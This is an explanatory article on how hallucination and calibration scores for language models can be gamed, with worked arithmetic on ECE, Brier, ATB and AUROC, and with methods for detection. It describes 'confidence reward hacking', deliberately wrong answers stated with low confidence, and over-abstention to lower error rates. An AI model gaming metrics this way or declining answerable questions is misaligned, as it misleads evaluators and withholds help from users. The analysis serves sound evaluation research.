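# Goodhart's Law in AI Evaluation: How Calibration and Hallucination Scores Are Gamed, and How to Detect and Limit It

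## What the scores measure and why optimising them can mislead

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975, and people have since observed it in school tests, citation counts and the click rates of social networks. Two kinds of score for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are vulnerable to it. Hallucination scores measure how often a model presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. Calibration scores compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Evaluators use both as proxy metrics because the real goal, a model that reliably separates what it can answer correctly from what it can't and conveys this usefully to the user, is hard to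 measure directly.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors, with accuracy only two percentage points lower, as one would hope from a model that had learned to recognise when it doesn't know the answer.

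A smaller model in the same family shows a drop of nearly the same size. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists gpt-5-thinking-nano at 11% right and 31% wrong, which leaves 58% declined. This is a third-party table, but its rows for the other two models agree with OpenAI's figures. If o4-mini skipped 58% of the questions at random, it would get about 10% of all questions right and 32% wrong, within about a point of the nano model's result.

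The arithmetic shows that an error rate can fall from 75% to about 32% without the model getting any better at choosing which questions to answer. The nano model may still choose better than chance. OpenAI describes it as an even smaller and faster version of the thinking model, so it would probably get fewer questions right than o4-mini if both attempted all of them. In that case, getting 11 right out of 42 attempts would take some skill in choosing questions. A buyer who saw only the two new error rates, 26% and 31%, would take them for similar improvements.

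### Right, wrong and declined

Graders of short factual questions usually sort each response into right, wrong or declined, and some add a category for partly right answers. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. *Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and *coverage* is the share of questions the model attempts. *Attempted precision* is the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly.

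The *hallucination rate* is some share of wrong answers, and the trouble is that evaluators disagree about what to divide by. OpenAI, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), divides by all questions. The benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions in six fields, divides by every response that was not correct, whether wrong, partly right or not attempted. The firm wants to know how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. One can also divide by attempts alone, which gives one minus attempted precision. Applied to the three models above, the choice makes a large difference:

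| Per cent, SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-thinking-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 24 | 22 | 11 |
| Wrong, of all questions | 75 | 26 | 31 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 | 58 |
| Coverage | 99 | 48 | 42 |
| Attempted precision | 24 | 46 | 26 |
| Wrong, of attempted questions | 76 | 54 | 74 |
| Wrong, of all responses not correct | 99 | 33 | 35 |

The mini model scores about 20 points better than the nano model when the denominator is attempts, and the two are nearly level when it is all non-correct responses. Both figures are valid, but a hallucination rate means very little without its denominator, and rates from different benchmarks may not be comparable at all.

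### Scoring confidence

A model can also state its confidence in an answer. *Calibration* is how closely that stated confidence matches how often answers given with that confidence are right. If a model gives ten answers with 70% confidence and seven are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major measures of how far a system is from perfect calibration. Two of them are common in work on language models.

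The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, starts by sorting answers into bins by confidence, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Within each bin the evaluator takes the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and finds the gap between them. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

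Here *B* is the number of bins, *N* the number of answers, *n<sub>b</sub>* the number of answers in bin *b*, ȳ<sub>b</sub> the share of those answers that were right and c̄<sub>b</sub> their mean confidence. Suppose a model gives 200 answers, which fall into two bins. The first bin has 150 answers with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 120 of them (0.80) are right. The second has 50 answers with a mean confidence of 0.55, and 25 of them (0.50) are right. The ECE is 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.125. Lower is better, and zero means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

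The *Brier score*, which began in weather forecasting, needs no bins. It takes the squared difference between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and averages over all answers:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer given with confidence 0.7 costs 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. Lower is again better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The algebra is short. If the true chance of being right is *p* and the model reports *c*, the expected score is

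$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when *c* equals *p*. With *p* at 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a claim of certainty.

As Lane sets out, a proper score averaged over a whole test equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for *resolution*, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were. Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets half its answers right and reports 50% confidence every time, it is calibrated but has no resolution, so a user can't tell which answers to trust. If it instead reports 80% on some answers and 20% on others, and is right at those rates, it is just as well calibrated and far more useful. ECE doesn't measure resolution, so a model can bring it to zero by reporting a constant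 confidence. The Brier score does include resolution, but it may also fall because a model knows more, so a lower score alone doesn't show whether resolution or knowledge has improved.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's rewording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

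Accuracy scores for language models ran into this problem before hallucination rates did. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark each answer right or wrong, and typically count a declined question as wrong. Under that rule, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, answering "September 10" gives it a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while declining to answer gives it none. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a main reason why hallucinations persist. Scores that penalise wrong answers are meant to correct this incentive, but optimising for them can lead models to decline too often.

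Strathern's wording does not explain why the measure fails, and the reason matters for preventing the failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy.

*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, picking the highest proxy value also selects for favourable error. Suppose a team has twenty checkpoints (saved versions of a model from a training run) and keeps the one with the lowest ECE on a few hundred questions. Some bins will hold only a handful of answers, so the measurement is noisy. Even if all twenty are equally well calibrated, the winner will on average look better than the typical checkpoint by nearly two standard deviations of that noise, and this lead will vanish on a fresh set of questions.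 Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, but a larger test set shrinks it.

*Extremal* Goodhart arises when the proxy reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is too strong for the instrument. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard offers a likely case in hallucination scoring. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on it, 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. Other models led on accuracy and on the firm's combined index. By the firm's definition, 1% means that MiniCPM5-1B gave a wrong answer to about one in a hundred of the questions it failed to get right, and left the rest unanswered or partly answered. A model that accurately identified the questions it couldn't answer would score like that, but so would a model that declined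 nearly everything. The second explanation looks more probable for a model whose name suggests only a billion parameters. Among mid-table models, a lower rate may well go with a better ability to identify such questions, but one can't assume that this holds at the lowest rates.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone sees that two things are correlated and forces one to change, but the other does not follow. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a database of linked facts, found that among models with comparable knowledge, those that abstain more hallucinate less. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the test's subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. A developer might therefore instruct a model to abstain more. But Llama's abstentions presumably followed from some internal sign that it lacked knowledge,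 since it still described as many subjects correctly as Gemma did. The instruction would make a model abstain more without giving it that sign. *KGHaluBench* also warns that some models abstain too much. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined just under half.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A model in training can exploit a reward in a similar way, whether or not it has intentions. If the training reward is higher for a wrong answer with low stated confidence than for an honest attempt at a hard question, training will favour deliberately wrong answers. This is called *confidence reward hacking*. The stated confidence is accurate, so the calibration score looks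 excellent, but the user gets a worthless answer.

The four types often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, and a real case may be hard to classify. The distinction is still useful because the types need different remedies. Adding test questions makes it less likely that a checkpoint scores well by luck, but it doesn't help with a model that declines every question, because the model will decline the new ones too.

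### When more optimisation is useless and when it does harm

Once a proxy stops tracking the goal, optimising it further can be useless, with the score improving while nothing else changes, or it can be harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the first case the *weak* Goodhart's law and the second the *strong* Goodhart's law.

They write the measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, the goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to the correlation between *M* and *G* as they narrow the selection to the very top scorers. The answer depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how likely very large gaps between measure and goal are. If goal and discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation fades extremely slowly and the goal keeps rising. If the goal has a ceiling and the discrepancy has an exponential tail, the goal rises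 and then stays flat however high the measure goes, which is the weak law. If the discrepancy follows a power law, so that huge gaps are rare but not negligible, the goal rises, peaks and then drops sharply, because beyond the peak a very high score is more likely to reflect a huge discrepancy than a good result.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the heavy-tailed case. If a measure correlates with the goal at 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few evaluators of language models could claim to know, even to one decimal place, how strongly their scores correlate with real usefulness.

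These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and add a milder category. In the *benign* case, the measure loses its correlation with the goal among top scorers, but the goal keeps rising. Optimising for a calibration score was therefore not necessarily a mistake, even if the score no longer ranks the best few models sensibly. They also construct a case in which large discrepancies tend to come with small values of the goal. In that case, the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises, and it falls faster when the discrepancy has a thinner tail, contrary to what the independent case would suggest.

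That last case is the most relevant to hallucination rates, although the theorems do not apply literally, because they concern measures that can grow without limit and an error rate cannot fall below zero. The similarity is in how the score relates to usefulness. The surest way to make no errors is to decline every question, so the model gets the best score when it is least useful. Tuning a model's confidence to the quirks of one test set is probably an example of the weak law, where the extra effort is wasted. The strong law applies when a team lowers the error rate by making the model refuse questions it would have answered correctly.

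### Training, selection and publicity

The optimisation pressure on a score depends on how people use it, and training on the score applies that pressure most directly. A developer includes the score, or something close to it, in the training reward, and many small updates push the model towards whatever raises that reward, including behaviour nobody anticipated. Training can therefore take a model well outside the range in which anyone has checked the score against the goal, and all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms can operate.

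A team that keeps the score out of training but uses it to choose among finished versions is still optimising for it. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers in effect optimise scores throughout a model's development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. When a team selects among finished versions, the optimisation pressure grows with the number of candidates, so a sweep over several hundred settings exerts much more than a choice between two versions. Selection can only find behaviour that some candidate already shows, so the typical danger is choosing a version that scored well by chance or one that happens to refuse often.

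Hallucination scores also serve as publicity. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025) announced that Claude had swept its hallucination leaderboard, with Claude 4.5 Haiku lowest at 28%, less than a third of the rate for GPT-5 (high) or Gemini 2.5 Pro. It added that the models with the highest accuracy tended to guess rather than abstain. OpenAI likewise said that its latest models have lower hallucination rates. Neither statement is improper, but buyers read such figures, rival developers know this, and each developer has a reason to favour the benchmark and the denominator that make its own model look good. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's Law with companies as the agents, and it can distort a published comparison even when no model was trained on the score.

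A score that attracts publicity tends to become a criterion for release, and can then easily become part of the training reward. Outsiders judging a claimed improvement should first ask which of these uses the score has had.

### One hundred questions

The arithmetic from here on uses an invented example. A model is asked 100 questions. Its answer has a 0.9 probability of being right on 60 of them and a 0.2 probability on the other 40. If it answers them all, it will on average get 54 of the 60 and 8 of the 40 right, for a total of 62 right and 38 wrong.

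The two probabilities represent the model's knowledge and stay fixed. Its stated confidence, the questions it declines and the wording around its answers can change. Its ability to distinguish the 60 questions from the 40 is a separate and important factor. If a score improves while the probabilities remain 0.9 and 0.2, the whole improvement comes from reporting. Some improvements in reporting are useful, because a user who learns that a question is among the 40 can look up the answer.

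## Scoring stated confidence: how calibration error falls without added knowledge

The simplest way to get a perfect calibration score is to state the same confidence for every answer, set to the model's average accuracy. In the 100-question example, the model gets 62 answers right on average. If it states 62% confidence every time, all 100 answers land in one bin, where the mean confidence and the expected share of right answers are both 0.62. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then zero, apart from random variation in how many answers the model gets right on a particular test.

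Now suppose the model states the true probabilities, 90% on the 60 strong questions and 20% on the 40 weak ones. The answers fall into two bins, and the gap in each is zero. The ECE is therefore zero again, the same score as the previous version.

To use the constant, a model needs only its overall accuracy on questions of this kind, which a developer can measure on a few hundred labelled questions. Training against ECE can push a model towards the constant without anyone intending it. Recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's confidence, can have the same effect. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) analyses a standard method that sorts labelled answers by confidence, divides them into groups of equal size, and replaces each stated confidence with the share of right answers in its group. With one group, this method produces exactly the constant 62%.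 More groups preserve more of the difference between questions the model answers well and those it answers badly, but each average is noisier because it is based on fewer answers. In the paper's analysis, the best number of groups grows with the cube root of the number of labelled answers, which suggests roughly ten groups for a thousand answers.

The constant is calibrated only for the mix of questions it came from. On a test with 20 strong questions and 80 weak ones, the model would get 34% right while still stating 62% confidence, for an ECE of 0.28. The truthful version's ECE would stay at zero.

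### What squared error adds

The Brier score easily distinguishes the two versions. With a constant 62% confidence, each right answer scores 0.38² and each wrong one 0.62², for an average of 0.236. With truthful confidence, the average is half that, 0.118.

The decomposition of a proper score explains the difference, and Sun and colleagues write it out for squared error. Write *ȳ* for overall accuracy and *ȳ<sub>c</sub>* for the share of right answers among those given with confidence *c*. Then

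$$\mathbb{E}[(y-c)^2] = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{outcome variance}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(\bar{y}_c-\bar{y})^2]}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-\bar{y}_c)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

Both versions give the same answers, so both have an outcome variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. Both also have zero miscalibration. Resolution is 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.62)² + 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.62)² = 0.118 for the truthful version and zero for the constant one. ECE measures only miscalibration, using absolute gaps instead of squared ones, so it omits resolution, the only term on which the two versions differ.

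ECE can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a third version states 100% on the strong questions and 40% on the weak ones. It is overconfident on both, and its ECE of 0.14 is much worse than that of the constant-confidence version, but its Brier score of 0.140 is far better. A developer can fix its overconfidence by relabelling 100% as 90% and 40% as 20%. Relabelling can't fix the constant-confidence version, because its stated confidence contains no information about which answers are right.

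The outcome variance makes Brier scores hard to compare between models of different accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% has a Brier score of 0.048, better than the truthful model's 0.118, even though it has zero resolution. A common remedy is the Brier skill score, the proportion by which a model's Brier score improves on what it would get by always stating its own average accuracy. The truthful model has a skill score of 0.50, and both constant-confidence models score zero.

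Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in 2008 that, for a wide class of measures, a score cannot be both proper and equitable, which is the meteorologists' term for giving every uninformative strategy the same mark. For example, if every question has a 62% chance of a right answer, a strictly proper score must favour stating 62% every time over stating 90% every time, although neither strategy distinguishes one question from another.

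### Hedging in weather forecasting

The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the Brier score in 1950 out of concern that the forecasts with the best marks might not be the most useful, and that forecasters might be "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. By the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), researchers thought of a score as a reward for getting human experts to state probabilities. The central argument for proper scores was that an expert's probability shouldn't depend on which reward is offered.

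Forecasters call this kind of gaming hedging, in a sense that goes back to the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein in 1967: a forecaster hedges by reporting a probability that differs from his real judgement because it has a better expected score. This is more exact than the everyday sense of vague wording. For example, a rule might set the penalty as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If the true chance of rain is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has the lowest expected penalty, 0.30, even though the forecaster isn't certain.

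Laurie Wilson, a weather researcher, uses "hedging" in its everyday sense of backing more than one outcome. Wilson points out that forecasts that avoid the extremes often do better on the Brier score, because it penalizes confident misses heavily. This isn't a flaw in the score if the forecaster really is unsure. But if he believes the probability is 90% and states 70% to be safe, his expected penalty rises by 0.2², or 0.04.

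The psychologist J. Frank Yates notes that proper scoring rules are supposed to discourage hedging when they are used to reward forecasters, but that a rule needn't be proper to describe how well a collection of forecasts matched events. ECE is therefore a fair description of a model that nobody has trained or selected on it, but problems begin when it is used to reward models.

A good calibration record proves little about what a forecaster knows. In the 1990s, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even how often it rains, can pass a calibration test in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days, provided the forecasts are chosen partly at random. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) derive this and related results from a single idea, which is to choose each forecast so that the expected track record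 can only improve.

In a simple version, suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days with a 60% forecast and on fewer than 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The forecaster chooses randomly between 60% and 70% for tomorrow. Rain would make the 60% record worse and the 70% record better, and a dry day would do the reverse. With suitable odds, the two effects nearly cancel whatever the weather does, and spacing the possible forecasts more closely reduces the remaining error. The forecaster can do this without knowing any meteorology, using only the past record and a random choice.

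A language model answering a fixed test can't do this, because it gets no feedback after each answer, but a service that adjusts its stated confidence from user feedback could.

### Why the truth can lose on a finite test

The constant has so far only tied with the truthful model on ECE, but on a finite test it usually gets a lower score. The expected ECE on 100 questions is about 0.027 for the constant and about 0.038 for the truthful model, because chance errors in opposite directions can cancel within the constant's single bin but not between the truthful model's two bins. A larger test shrinks both figures but leaves the truthful model's about 40% higher.

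Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove a general form of this. For ECE the proof takes one line, since a sum of absolute gaps is never smaller than the absolute value of their sum:

$$\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\rvert \;\ge\; \Bigl\lvert\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b)\Bigr\rvert = \lvert\bar{y}-\bar{c}\rvert$$

The right-hand side is the model's ECE if it stated its mean confidence *c̄* every time. A model can therefore state its average confidence on every question without raising its ECE, whatever the outcomes. Hartline and colleagues show that this also holds for several more refined measures, including the smooth calibration error and the distance to calibration, which researchers designed to avoid ECE's sudden jumps when confidence changes slightly.

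In their more drastic worked example, each question's true probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3, with all values equally likely, and the evaluator groups answers by their exact stated confidence. The calibration error of a model that always states 50% shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, to about 0.004 on 10,000. A model that truthfully states each probability gives a different number each time, so every answer forms its own group. The share of right answers in each group is then either 0 or 1, so the gap between that share and the stated confidence is at least 1/3 and averages about 0.48, however many questions the evaluator adds. Even a model that always states slightly more than 50%, and so is slightly miscalibrated, scores better than the truthful one.

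### Choosing the bins

Evaluators use wider bins to avoid groups of one, but the choice of bins provides another way to manipulate the score. Too many bins bring back the noise that penalises the truthful model, while too few let errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model in the 100-question example states 61% on its strong questions and 63.5% on its weak ones, so it is more confident where it is less accurate. With ten equal bins, every answer falls between 60% and 70%, and the mean confidence of 0.62 equals the accuracy, so the ECE is zero. With forty bins, the two groups separate and the ECE is 0.35.

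A model rewarded for low ECE can learn to keep its confidence inside one bin. A developer can get a similar benefit by computing ECE with several bin counts and publishing the lowest result. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, found that the number of bins can change which model looks better. They saved many checkpoints while training image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and applied temperature scaling to each checkpoint. Temperature scaling fits a single number on separate data to make all confidences sharper or softer. On 5,000 test images, the relation between the usual calibration error and the error rate reversed when they reduced the number of bins from 2,000 to 5. With some bin counts, the usual calibration error rose late in training, so better classifiers looked less calibrated.

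An evaluator can fix the bins before seeing results and report the score for more than one bin count. This limits the developer's choice of bins but not which confidences the model states. The evaluator can also estimate the score expected from chance alone. As Lane explains, this can be done by keeping the stated confidences, simulating right and wrong answers as if those confidences were correct, and computing the measure on many simulated tests. In the 100-question example, this gives an average ECE near 0.04 for the truthful model, so an observed value of 0.04 would be no evidence of miscalibration.

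### A calibration measure that favours the truth

Hartline and colleagues call a measure *truthful* if no other report has a lower expected error than the true probabilities. The Brier score meets this condition, but it doesn't isolate calibration, since a perfectly calibrated model can keep a score of 0.236 however large the test becomes. Hartline and colleagues wanted a truthful measure that goes to zero for calibrated models as the test grows and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones.

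Their solution, the *averaged two-bin calibration error* or ATB, uses two bins with a movable boundary *q*. Answers with confidence below *q* go into one bin and the rest into the other. In each bin, the evaluator adds up confidence minus outcome over all answers and squares the total. ATB is the sum of the two squares, divided by *N*² and averaged over all positions of *q* between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{ATB}(c,y)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{c_i<q}(c_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\ge q}(c_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right)\right]$$

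There is no need to sample *q*. Sorting the answers by confidence is enough to compute the average exactly.

The important step is one that ATB omits. A squared version of binned ECE divides each bin's total by the size of the bin. As a result, each bin adds about the same amount of noise whether it holds ten answers or a thousand, and a model can cut the noise by merging its answers into fewer bins. ATB has no such division. If the outcomes are independent, their variances simply add up, and the total is the same however the answers are divided. With *p<sub>i</sub>* as the true probability that answer *i* is right,

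$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ATB}(c,y)] = \mathrm{ATB}(c,p)+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)$$

No report can change the second term. The first is zero when the model reports the true probabilities, so nothing can beat the truth.

Under ATB, other reports can still tie with the truth. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a test with two questions whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. Reporting 50% for both gives an expected smooth calibration error of 0.188, lower than the 0.234 for reporting the true probabilities. The expected ATB is 0.094 in both cases. They tie because the questions are fixed and their true probabilities average exactly 50%. If the evaluator instead draws the questions at random from a larger pool, some draws are harder than others. Unlike a constant 50%, truthful confidence changes with the difficulty, which makes truthful reporting strictly best in that setting.

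Hartline and colleagues also show that when questions are drawn at random, a calibrated model's expected ATB is its Brier score divided by the number of questions. On 100 questions, that gives 0.0024 for the constant 62% and 0.0012 for the truthful model. ATB's preference for resolution comes from the Brier score and weakens as the test grows. On 10,000 questions, a model that states 91% and 21% where the truth is 90% and 20% has an expected ATB of about 0.00008. The constant scores better, at 0.00002, although its Brier score is twice as high. ATB removes the incentive to depart from the truth, but it is still a calibration measure, so evaluators shouldn't use it to rank models by how informative their confidence is.

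The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent. A benchmark with ten questions about the same obscure person probably violates this assumption, because a model is likely to get many of them right or wrong together.

### Several possible answers

For a model that gives a probability for each option on a multiple-choice test, Lane distinguishes calibration of the top option alone, of each option separately, and of the whole set of probabilities together. The first is the most common and the least demanding.

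Lu and colleagues extend the truthful approach to all of these. When options are scored separately, the evaluator computes the squared error for each option, without dividing by bin size, and averages the results. This measure is truthful as long as the bins are formed without using the outcomes. In their image experiments, rankings by this measure were much more stable when the number of bins changed.

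Scoring the top option requires a correction because the model chooses which option that is. Suppose the most likely option has a 50% chance of being right and the next has 30%. If the model picks an option with true probability *q* and reports that probability honestly, chance adds *q*(1 − *q*) to the expected error, before division by *N*². That is 0.25 for the most likely option and 0.21 for the other, so the model scores better by giving the worse answer. Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the error rate divided by the number of questions. The contribution becomes 1 − *q*², which is 0.75 for the most likely option and 0.91 for the other, so the better answer now scores better. Training rewards that combine correctness with confidence use a similar idea.

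Lu and colleagues' guarantees are about ranking nearly calibrated models, and Lu and colleagues warn that language models may not meet this condition after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. They ran their experiments on image classifiers, so the stability they found may not hold for a chatbot's stated confidence.

### What calibration is still good for

A user can take a calibrated number at face value. Suppose a user of the 100-question model gains 1 point by relying on a right answer, loses 2 by relying on a wrong one, and gets 0 by looking the answer up. Relying on an answer then gains points on average if its chance of being right is above two thirds. If the model always stated 90%, the user would rely on every answer and score 62 − 76 = −14 points. If it always stated 62%, the user would look everything up and score 0. With truthful confidence, the user would rely on the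 60 strong answers and look up the rest, scoring 54 − 12 = 42 points.

Calibration saved this user 14 points, and resolution added another 42. The saving from calibration has a theoretical guarantee. Hartline and colleagues cite a proof that ECE limits how much anyone can lose by taking stated confidence at face value instead of reinterpreting it in the best possible way. A low ECE therefore protects people from being misled by the numbers, even if the numbers are of little use to them. This protection matters when other software acts on the confidence automatically, or when an operator lets answers above a fixed confidence threshold go out unchecked.

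The more informative of two calibrated models is always at least as useful. A user given the truthful 90% and 20% can still treat every answer as 62%, but a user given only the constant 62% can't recover the separate figures. Lu and colleagues prove that, under a truthful measure, the more informative of two calibrated models never has the higher expected error.

### Which measures to report

The *logarithmic score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it is proper, but it has no upper limit, so one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average infinite. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence ranks the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC is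 0.5 if every answer has the same confidence and 1 if the ranking is perfect.

The table shows each measure for variations on the 100-question example, ignoring sampling noise. Each pair gives the confidence on strong and weak questions. The ECE bins are narrow enough to separate the two confidence levels.

| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
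| Truthful, 90% / 20% | 62 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.395 | 0.86 |
| Constant 62% | 62 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.664 | 0.50 |
| Constant 90% | 62 | 0.28 | 0.314 | 0.940 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident, 100% / 40% | 62 | 0.14 | 0.140 | infinite | 0.86 |
| Nearly flat, 51% / 49% | 62 | 0.35 | 0.243 | 0.679 | 0.86 |
| Deliberately wrong on weak questions, 90% / 0% | 54 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.195 | 0.93 |

AUROC measures resolution by how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and ignores the confidence values themselves. The nearly flat version gets the same 0.86 as the truthful one, although a user who took its confidence at face value would treat every answer as a coin toss. This makes AUROC a good complement to ECE. If ECE falls while AUROC doesn't change, the model has probably only shifted its confidence values, which may still help users. If ECE falls and AUROC drops towards 0.5, the confidence is collapsing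 to a constant.

A proper score is the safer target for training or for choosing between versions. The Brier score is more practical than the logarithmic score when models state 0% or 100%, as the overconfident row shows. The logarithmic score makes more sense where a confident error would be disastrous and the developer wants the penalty to reflect that. Reports of either score should include its decomposition or AUROC, so that readers can tell better calibration from better resolution. ECE is adequate for describing calibration if the bins are fixed in advance, but ATB is the better choice if calibration itself is a condition for release.

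All of these measures treat the model's answers as fixed and score only the confidence attached to them. The last row shows confidence reward hacking on the weak questions. The model in that row gets eight fewer questions right than the truthful model but matches or beats it on every confidence measure in the table. The loss shows up only in the accuracy column, so an evaluator should publish accuracy next to any confidence score.

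## Scoring short answers when the model may decline

Accuracy exposes a model that answers wrongly on purpose, but it never rewards declining. In the 100-question example, a model that answers everything gets 62 right on average. If it declines the 40 weak questions, it loses the 8 it would have got right and scores 54. It also avoids 32 wrong answers, but accuracy gives no credit for that, so the more careful model scores lower.

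Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing every time is the best policy under any grader that gives no credit for a wrong answer or a refusal. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

Their survey covered ten evaluations from popular leaderboards, and only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade responses to real user chats on a 10-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations, so a partly invented answer can score higher than "I don't know".

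### Where the guesses come from

An incentive to guess would do little harm if models rarely lacked an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that plausible errors are a normal result of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Their argument links producing true statements to recognising them. Take an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them, accepting a statement if its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

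$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of statements that the sorting puts on the wrong side, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training text gives them. Pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the text better. A small *δ* is a kind of calibration, but it concerns the probability that the model produces a text, not the confidence it states to a user.

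Birthdays are the clearest case because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the others, and the sorting does little better than chance. With err<sub>sort</sub> near one half, the bound puts the error rate on such birthdays near 100%. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the bound already counts such replies as valid and a model that imitates text full of birthdays will still produce them.

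Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong.

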